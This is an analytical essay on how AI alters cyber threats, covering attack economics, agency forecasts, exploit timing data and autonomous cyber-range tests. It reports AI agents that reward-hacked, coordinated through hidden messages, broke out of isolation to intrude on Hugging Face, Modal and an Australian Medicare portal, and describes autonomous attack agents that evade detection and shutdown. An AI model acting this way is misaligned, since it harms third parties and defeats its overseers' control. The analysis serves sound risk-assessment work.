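|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger firms | 1,000 | $20,000 | $300 | $397.50 |
| Small firms | 9,000 | $2,000 | −$60 | $37.50 |
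| Sole traders | 90,000 | $200 | −$96 | $1.50 |

In this example, the group has 5,000 working hours a year. Before AI, it spent them all on the larger firms, 20 of which paid a total of $400,000. With AI, the same hours cover 50,000 targets: all the larger firms, all the small firms and 40,000 sole traders. The group now has 1,000 victims, who lose a total of $920,000. The number of victims has risen fiftyfold, but the money stolen has little more than doubled, because 800 of the victims lose only $200 each. A police force that counts reports would therefore see a much larger effect from AI than a bank that counts losses.

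The result depends on how convincing the automated messages are. If they fooled only 1% of targets, the group would need $250 from each success to break even, so the small firms would still be worth attacking but the sole traders would not. At $2.50 a target, the attack also costs about 300,000 times as much as one of Herley's spam emails, and its total cost still grows with each target.

AI can also lower an attacker's one-time costs. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a simple model that Carlini and colleagues published in 2025, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Suppose a specialist accounting program has 200 users and an attacker could make $50 from each. An exploit that costs $30,000 to develop would lose money, but one that costs $1,000 would be profitable. Obscurity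 has given programs with few users some protection, which cheap exploits would remove.

Herley points out that mass production works against attackers by lowering the price of stolen goods. If criminals have too few "mules" (people who move stolen money through their own accounts), stealing more bank passwords will just make each password worth less. A tenfold rise in password thefts need not bring a tenfold rise in losses.

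### What the security agencies expected

Since its January 2024 table, the UK's NCSC has described AI mainly as a way to speed up familiar techniques. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the agency judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for reconnaissance, social engineering, basic malware, vulnerability research and sorting stolen data. It expected this to increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors".

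The analysts thought the most significant development would be AI help with finding flaws and writing exploits. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. They considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. They also warned that "technical surprise is likely". The assessment drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, but it contains almost no figures that an outsider could check.

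A year later, in June 2026, the cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a much more urgent joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected AI to transform attack and defence within months, not years. They also described effects beyond throughput, writing that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and increases the sophistication of attacks as well as their speed and scale.

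The warning gives no figures either, but there had been plenty of news about AI models in the meantime, including the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April and a change in the UK AISI's estimate of the pace of progress. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that models can complete reliably. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months.

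The Five Eyes agencies recommended exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing patches faster, replacing unsupported software and rehearsing for a breach, and they acknowledged that none of this advice was new. This fits the view that AI mostly accelerates existing techniques, because the usual precautions would be less useful against new techniques.

In November 2026 the NCSC extended its forecast to 2028, with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) and its annual review. In the review's AI chapter, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judged that AI was highly likely to increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" of hostile actors but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the agency's head, expected a possible surge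 in incidents "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because people could now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale.

Some predictions had become more specific. In May 2025 the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. By November 2026 it thought it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The later judgement is more confident, although the odds aren't directly comparable because the predictions concern different events.

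The evidence in November came mostly from repairs. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. These repairs are good evidence that AI speeds up the search for flaws, but they provide little information about attacks. Martin reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

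On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The evidence this time was a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards turned off, broke into the network in every completed run.

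KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. The agency did not regard the test as proof that AI could reliably defeat well-defended organisations. But it told them to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It expected freely downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027.

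That test makes the 2025 forecast about automation look too cautious, but it doesn't quite refute it, because Zero Energy has no security staff to notice and stop an intruder. The forecast that AI would mainly improve existing methods has held up better, though AISI also found that the models did original security research and built their own tools, which goes beyond speeding up existing work.

### Measured changes in speed

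If AI speeds up attacks, the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation should shrink. The most quoted figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at an estimated −7 days for 2025, meaning that, on average, exploitation began before a patch existed.

That is down from 63 days in 2018–19, but most of the fall came too early for AI to be the cause. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) gives 44 days in 2020, 32 in 2021–22, 5 in 2023 and −1 in 2024. So 58 days of the 70-day fall had happened by 2023, before the July 2024 tests in which Wan and colleagues still found no advantage from AI in exploiting flaws.

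The mean also combines attacks on flaws that have no patch yet (zero-days) with attacks on flaws already patched. If attackers exploit one flaw 20 days before its patch and another six days after, the mean is −7 days. It would fall further if they used more zero-days, even if they got no faster at exploiting known flaws.

Figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, help to separate these effects. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that the share of newly exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the share fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation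 fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

Attackers got to known flaws sooner, while early exploitation made up a smaller share of the total, which is roughly the pattern that throughput uplift would produce. But the figures cover only six months and can't show whether the attackers used AI.

The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, another security company, also shows acceleration. The median time for a flaw to be added to the US government's list of known exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. The number of serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Rapid7's median is much shorter than VulnCheck's because the companies measure different intervals, and it depends partly on how quickly officials update the list.

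The volume of attacks has risen much less than the warnings might suggest. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026, an annual rate about 12% higher. The share of published flaws that were exploited fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later. VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on only 14 of 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI tools. In an April Reuters report carried by Daily Maverick (2026), Horne said the NCSC was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week.

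None of these counts would record an increase in the number of victims per flaw. If criminals used one old flaw against 10,000 small firms instead of 100, VulnCheck's total would not change, and few of the attacks would be serious enough to be included in the NCSC's. Herley's argument implies this kind of growth when labour becomes cheap.

### Measured changes in cost

There is less evidence on cost, and it comes from tests. On Zero Energy, the median cost per successful break-in was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, about 60% lower. KBY Technologies reports that the fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A third, older model never succeeded. All three models came out between July and November 2026, so the fall in cost took a few months at most.

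These figures compare one model with another, so they don't directly measure the saving over human labour. A skilled human tester would almost certainly charge more than $168 for a day and would probably need more than a day. But a real attacker would also have to pay for servers, ways to avoid detection and someone to turn the access into money. A misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

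At these prices, AI makes only some targets worth attacking. If $168 bought a 10% chance of robbing a real company, the attacker would need to expect more than $1,680 from a success to make a profit. Plenty of small businesses would meet that threshold, but most households probably would not.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models, and so far they may have gained more from them. They produced most of the record number of patches in 2026. Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, thinks frontier models are currently more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The small number of attacks on AI-discovered flaws supports this, though attackers have no reason to announce which flaws they found with AI.

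In its annual report, the NCSC expected defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. The British government is spending money on this basis. Martin reports £70 million for a centre that will look for flaws across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. A pilot on government networks had already found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

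Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's own technology chiefs, was less optimistic in September. Martin (2026) describes his reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent can tell whether it has succeeded, because the exploit either works or doesn't, and the attacker loses little when an attempt fails. A defender's agent often has no such signal, and it works on live systems, where installing a bad patch or blocking the wrong traffic can cause the disruption the agent was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and be accountable for it, which takes time.

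Chismon's point and the annual report's are compatible. Chismon described what defenders can safely automate now, while the annual report described a future advantage and warned that defenders would gain it only with investment and discipline. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports for analysts, and judging other actions partly by how easily someone could reverse them. By that test, an agent might be allowed to disconnect a laptop without human approval, but not a hospital's main server.

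The objection that defenders gain speed too is stronger for finding flaws than for fixing them. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but only 126 have so far led to published entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws. Some of the rest may be duplicates or may have been fixed quietly, so the gap does not show how many remain unfixed. Organisations are also slow to fix flaws they know about. According to figures xm4ch1ne collected from the security company Edgescan, serious flaws in web applications take roughly 48 to 76 days to fix on average, with little sign of improvement.

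Faster discovery of flaws can even hurt the organisations that are slowest to patch them. When a software company releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and AI makes that comparison quicker. If a thousand patches come out in a month, a business that installs them within days is safer, but one that takes two months gives attackers time to exploit the flaws the patches reveal. The NCSC predicted this kind of "digital divide" in May 2025. The divide leaves behind systems so old that their makers no longer issue patches, and in December 2026 the agency advised replacing those exposed to the internet or taking them offline.

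## What autonomous systems add to the risk

A criminal who uses AI to write malware or send more phishing emails still has to carry out the attack. An AI agent can now do that part too, and in 2026 agents also broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. The label "autonomous-system risk" covers three situations, which call for different evidence and different defences:

- **Delegated attack.** A person chooses the target and leaves most of the work to an agent. Skilled people could do the same work, given enough time.
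- **Unattended operation.** The attack works only because no human is in the loop. For example, an agent might adapt and persist for weeks inside a network that outside commands can't reach, or run more intrusions at once than anyone could supervise.
- **Undirected harm.** An agent does damage that no person asked for, perhaps while looking for the answer to a research question.

Google DeepMind's 2025 definition clearly includes delegated attacks. Its phrase "autonomous cyber agents" is broad enough to cover unattended operations, although it doesn't require an agent to work alone for any length of time. Undirected harm fits the definition badly, because the definition is about attacks and undirected harm has no attacker.

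### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of a delegated attack. In mid-September 2025 the company detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

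The group had built a framework in which Claude split each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to other copies of itself. After an operator entered a target, the agents mapped its systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines, and sorted the stolen data by value to spies. The agents also kept written records, so the operators could resume an attack after a break or hand it over to another team.

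Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one of the company's examples, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person's share of the time was about 1% to 14%.

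Even that small share limits the size of a campaign. If each target needs three ten-minute approvals, one operator working eight hours a day could handle 16 targets a day. A campaign against 30 organisations would then take about two days, but one against 10,000 would take almost two years.

Claude's errors also took up human time. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

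Outside researchers soon criticised the account. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender objected that Anthropic had made bold claims without evidence others could verify. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Zugec's complaint is fair, because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders.

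The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred the model's autonomy largely from the pace of activity, which reached several operations per second. No person could type commands that fast, but ordinary scanning programs also work faster than people, and the group relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools. The pace is therefore good evidence of automation, but weaker evidence about how much of the judgement came from the model.

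Anthropic also suggested that less experienced groups could now mount attacks on this scale. The campaign doesn't show that, because this group was well resourced and had to build its own framework. A year later, attackers no longer needed to build their own. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC of incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally designed for authorised security testing. The agency had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September 2026. It thought attackers' costs had fallen largely because these frameworks are widely available and work with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

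The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that the agents' tools offered "no new capability" to a typical attacker. So far, then, the delegated attacks it has seen look like throughput uplift, with the agent as the extra labour. (That overlap is one reason to doubt that autonomy is a separate category.)

### How far agents get without help

Real incidents show what some attackers have managed, but outsiders cannot see how much human help the agent had. AISI avoids this problem by testing models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built by experts. The model gets a goal and some initial access to the network, then has to reach the goal without human help.

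| Range | What it simulates | Model | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | As above | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | As above | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
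| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | As above | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | As above | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber attack test. AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the test, on a network with no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives later results for both models. The rise from three successes to six could easily be chance, with only ten attempts each, but no earlier model had solved Cooling Tower.

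These ranges were easier to attack than a well-defended company. They had no defenders and little defensive software, and AISI did not penalise a model for setting off alerts, so models could get further than they would if alerts had consequences.

AISI built Zero Energy to be harder. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The NCSC reviewed the design. When the results came out in December, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

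The fictional company in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate sections. The models started on a machine with network access but no passwords for the company's systems. Their only instruction was to take control of the research section by recovering its main administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password).

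GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6. Both cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

Automated protection ran on the machines, but AISI gave several caveats to the result besides the disabled safeguards and the lack of security staff. The testers had turned off one of Windows's built-in security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users, old equipment or cloud services. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing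 machines.

The router error matters most for interpreting the result because it let the models skip part of the attack chain. The test is therefore better evidence of what they can do once inside than of how they would get in. AISI thinks the models could do better with improved software around them, a larger budget or a human guide. It did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

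Even with these reservations, the change since April is large. In about seven months, the best result went from three successes in ten attempts on a weakly defended network to success in every completed run on a hardened one. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the company's highest threshold for cyber capability.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports clearer limits in a different test, which used challenges on real software and hardware, including a search for zero-days. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult class. The two sets of results are compatible because a simulated company network is a very different target from a single heavily protected product.

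### The gap in ATT&CK

Defenders need a way to record when an AI agent has chained the phases of an attack together, but the ATT&CK catalogue of attacker behaviour doesn't provide one yet. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the catalogue with the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched all 13,873 observed actions to existing entries, but found no entries for an AI system that runs the whole chain autonomously, decides in real time where to go next, or acts with no human intervention.

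The espionage group is their main example. It used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, compared with a median of 16 for all accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Yet the group scored 100 out of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, while the average was 46.8. An analyst who only counted techniques would have placed it among dozens of medium-risk cases. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the framework the group built, which let the model carry out techniques in sequence and choose among them.

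This rests heavily on one group and on a score that Anthropic designed. One can also defend the ATT&CK catalogue as it stands, because it lists what attackers do and has no entry for a human operator's decisions either. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password leaves much the same trace whether a person or an agent chose the password.

Whether a person or an agent chooses the next step in an attack affects how a defender can respond. A security team may have an hour to disconnect a compromised machine when a person is in control, but an agent may have moved on within seconds. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing signals to detect such behaviour, including long sequences of autonomous actions and AI-directed changes of course.

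Full delegation was still unusual in the data. About 69% of the accounts used AI to develop malware or other tools, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move through a victim's network. Those 54 had above-average risk scores. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, which may be partly because Anthropic had become better at detecting such accounts.

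### Operations with no human in the loop

Programs that spread without an operator are older than language models. In November 1988 the Morris worm infected thousands of computers within 24 hours, about a tenth of those on the internet. But it could only use the methods written into its code. An AI agent could change its method when a defence stopped it, and might keep going as long as it had a computer to run on.

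In March 2026 researchers published a long study of such systems, which they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. They define a HACCA as a system that can plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. Hacking skill alone would not be enough. A HACCA would also have to do five things that human operators now do for their tools:

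1. Set up and maintain the computers, network connections and software it runs on.
2. Coordinate its copies, with secure communication and a shared store of knowledge.
3. Obtain money and computing power, whether by paying for them or by breaking into cloud accounts.
4. Avoid detection and shutdown.
5. Adapt to new defences and improve its own abilities, for instance by adding copies or better supporting software.

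A person could do some of this for the agent, such as renting the servers or restarting the agent after a shutdown. But each contact gives investigators another chance to identify the attacker. The researchers think this could push attackers to give their agents more autonomy even when they would rather stay in control.

Persistence is difficult because small risks add up. An agent with a 2% chance each day of making a mistake that gets it caught has about an 82% chance of lasting ten days, but only a 30% chance of lasting 60. For an even chance of lasting 60 days, it would have to cut the daily risk to about 1.1%. If ten copies ran the original 2% risk independently, the chance that at least one lasted 60 days would be 97%. But a defender who caught one copy would probably learn how to find the others, so the fourth and fifth abilities on the list matter as much as the number of copies.

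Zero Energy tested only part of this. The Astra models worked without human help, but a month is nearly 50 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Nobody was trying to catch the models, and they didn't have to pay for their own computing or keep themselves running.

The HACCA researchers suggested 2028–2030 as a reasonable guess for when such systems might become feasible. They extended two trends, in which the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every seven months in software engineering and every eight months in cybersecurity. They called this a naive extrapolation and warned that the tasks behind the trends may not reflect what a HACCA would need. AISI had meanwhile cut its estimate of the doubling time in cybersecurity from eight months to 4.7. Starting from March 2026, the same calculation at the faster rate gives a range from about spring 2027 to the end of 2028.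 This is still a naive extrapolation, because skill at timed tasks may grow much faster than a system's ability to stay hidden and fund itself.

The same researchers treat a HACCA as a new tool for attackers and also as a possible new threat actor, if its operators lose control of it. That could happen through misalignment (the system pursuing goals its makers didn't intend), sabotage, or a failure that spreads from one agent to another. They don't think this is likely with early HACCAs, because a runaway system would have to support itself, stick to its own objectives and resist everyone trying to shut it down. But they warn that it may be hard to predict when systems will become able to sustain themselves. They also worry that an agent spying on a military network could accidentally disrupt systems connected to the control of nuclear weapons, leaving governments little time to prevent escalation.

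### Agents that nobody told to attack

Undirected harm has already occurred. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a data site for Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent had been doing a health research task. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed public and non-public files.

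The Australian government revealed the breach in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct effects minor, but Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that he complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the incident might have compromised three other government systems. Much of the anger was about the months OpenAI took to disclose the breach, as Kobie (2026) describes in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts showing that the Australian government was responsible for some of the delay.

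OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a much fuller first-hand account of an incident in July, when agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

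The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Instead, they left messages for one another in a shared internal service, got online and looked for solutions to their tasks on other companies' systems. Some searched for flaws or passwords, while others coordinated. The effects reached several organisations:

- **Hugging Face:** agents ran code on dozens of servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents using a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.
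- **Modal, a cloud computing company:** an agent took control of part of an application that belonged to one of Modal's customers.
- **OpenAI:** agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. Heavy agent activity had already caused an outage in an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI says customer data and products were unaffected.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the scale at about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days.

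Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI understood it. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The company traced its connection to the attack the next day and announced it on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

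In late May an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access, but the people who handled the July outage didn't realise what these signs meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the evaluations. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persisting with tasks that appeared impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. In reward hacking, a model gets a good score in a way its developers didn't intend, such as by looking up the answer.

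The agents rarely gave up, and the models that drove the incident were using unusually high reasoning effort. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (about 22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. One remedy is to let agents report that they can't do a task and to stop rewarding endless attempts.

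The agents spent days breaking into another company's systems, and much of that effort did nothing to improve their scores. Most of them had already obtained the hidden answers by cheating, but they had read online that the scoring would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include that check.

Misunderstanding cannot explain everything the agents did. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a different agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A group of agents can therefore fail in a way that tests of a single agent would miss.

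"Nobody told them to attack" is only partly true in this case, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, though not Hugging Face, and had deliberately lowered their safeguards. The Medicare case is in one way more worrying, since a health research task gives an agent no reason to break into anything, and similar tasks are far more common than hacking evaluations.

People disagree about what kind of failure the July incident was. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and attributes much of it to misaligned models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI", and distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding systems allowed. Other incidents partly support the second view. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly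 by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Better isolation would have prevented many of these cases, whatever the models were inclined to do.

But isolation can't be enough on its own, because an agent needs access to outside systems to do useful research or office work. At OpenAI, the models also got around the isolation. The company has responded with stricter alignment requirements, closer monitoring of the models' reasoning, and tighter restrictions on internet access.

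The July agents also showed some of the abilities a HACCA would need. They coordinated, divided up the work, collected credentials and found new routes after OpenAI closed the old ones. But they had no independent source of computing power and depended on OpenAI's evaluation runs, which the company could stop. They also got in each other's way. One agent wrote that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause.

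Threat assessors need to know how often such intrusions happen, but they can't calculate a rate from the incidents alone. Four intrusions would be alarming in 10,000 agent tasks but might be tolerable in ten billion if the damage stayed small. The count is also uncertain. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but Australians waited months to hear about theirs, and an agent that reads a few non-public files during ordinary research may leave no sign that anyone thinks to look for.

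## Whether the three categories are distinct

Assessors who list capability uplift, throughput uplift and autonomous-system risk as three concerns assume that the three differ enough to rank against one another. Rodriguez and colleagues name them without defending that assumption. The best case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Each category changes a different term of expected harm. Capability uplift adds actors or raises their chance of success, throughput uplift adds attempts, and autonomous systems add harm that no attacker intended.
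2. Each needs a different test: a trial with novices, a measurement of time and cost, or a simulated network that a model attacks alone.
3. Each calls for a different defence.
4. Assessors should therefore rank each one separately.

### How well the premises hold

The claim about expected harm is the weakest. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates how AI changes the number of actors, attempts per actor, chance of success and damage per success in nine attack scenarios. Because these four terms multiply, it uses logarithms to calculate how much each contributes to an increase. If AI doubles the number of actors, quadruples the chance of success and changes nothing else, expected harm rises eightfold. The method attributes two-thirds of that increase to the chance of success and one-third to the number of actors, since the logarithm of four is twice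 that of two.

If each category had its own term, throughput uplift should appear mostly as more attempts per actor. But the number of attempts per actor was not the largest driver in any of the nine scenarios. No other term dominated either, and a term that mattered a great deal in one scenario could be irrelevant in another. The estimators expected few extra attempts because attackers who strike more often risk arrest, and many lack the infrastructure.

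These numbers deserve limited trust because most of them came from language models playing the part of experts. Human experts also estimated one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and expected a much larger increase in harm, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. But the overlap between categories doesn't depend on the numbers. The same work defines "volume uplift" as the growth in actors multiplied by the growth in attempts per actor, so it includes both new novices and more frequent attempts by existing professional gangs.

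The tests overlap too. Rodriguez and colleagues would judge AI help with a difficult phase of an attack by how long the phase takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the attacker still needs and how easily the AI can repeat it on other targets. They propose combining the results into a single "cost differential score", because they think the main risk is that AI makes it easy to carry out phases that were expensive, slow or highly skilled. On that view, a lack of skill adds to the time or money an attack requires, since the attacker could make up for it by training or by paying an expert.

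A single score works well where experts are easy to hire, but it can hide the most important change, which is an attack becoming affordable to someone who couldn't pay for it before. Halving the price of an attack from $100,000 to $50,000 saves a state agency some money but doesn't help a teenager with $500, whereas halving it from $1,000 to $500 lets the teenager afford it. Tests of autonomy are easier to distinguish from the other two kinds because they don't involve people at all.

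Whether the defences differ depends on who is defending. An AI developer can take a different measure against each category. It can restrict a model to vetted users, look for accounts that run hundreds of attacks at once, and limit what its own agents can access. A patched server protects a hospital from novices, professionals and stray agents alike, so the hospital has little reason to care which of them it stopped. That is probably why the Five Eyes agencies could recommend one list of precautions for the whole range of AI-assisted attacks.

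### One tool with several effects

The same agent can provide capability uplift by helping a novice write a first working exploit, and throughput uplift by helping an expert write ten in a day. An assessor who classifies the agent under only one of these categories will miss the other effect.

The three labels describe a tool's effects on particular people, not the tool itself, so one tool can have several labels. Assessors therefore have to name the actor each time they apply a label and count each extra attack only once.

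The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, divided the categories differently in a February 2024 report. It grouped AI that helps less sophisticated actors get started with AI that helps them do more, since both could increase the volume of opportunistic crime. It treated AI that improves the abilities of sophisticated attackers, such as states, separately. This grouping is useful for planning for the number of incidents, but it can mislead about harm. Suppose an AI agent enables 100 novices to start making five attempts a year each, and also lets 50 established criminals go from ten attempts a year to 20. Each change adds 500 attempts. If the novices succeed 1% of the time and the established criminals 10%, the novices add five successful attacks and the criminals add 50.

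### When repetition becomes a new ability

Throughput uplift is supposed to give attackers more of what they could already do. Yet an attacker who almost always fails can become one who almost always succeeds, just by trying more often. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then:

Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from about 1% with ten attempts to about 99% with 5,000, even though no single attempt is more likely to succeed.

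Some scales for grading attackers count more labour as more capability. RAND's operational capability scale grades them largely by labour and money. At the lowest level, OC1, the attacker is one amateur with up to $1,000 and several days, while an OC3 operation can use ten people and $1 million. If AI agents cheaply supplied the work of nine more people, an attacker would move up the scale through extra labour alone.

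Speed can have the same effect. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out that the need to plan cyber operations far in advance can stop them from serving military goals. An attack that takes six months to prepare can't support an invasion that starts next week, however skilled the team. If AI cut the preparation to three days, commanders would have a new option.

A defender of the categories can answer that capability uplift already covers these cases if the assessor states a goal and a deadline. For example, the assessor might say that an actor "can" break into a particular network if the chance of doing so within a year is better than even. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, that takes 693 attempts. An increase from ten attempts a year to 600 is then only throughput uplift, while an increase to 700 is also capability uplift. The threshold is arbitrary, but an assessor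 who sets it in advance can apply it consistently.

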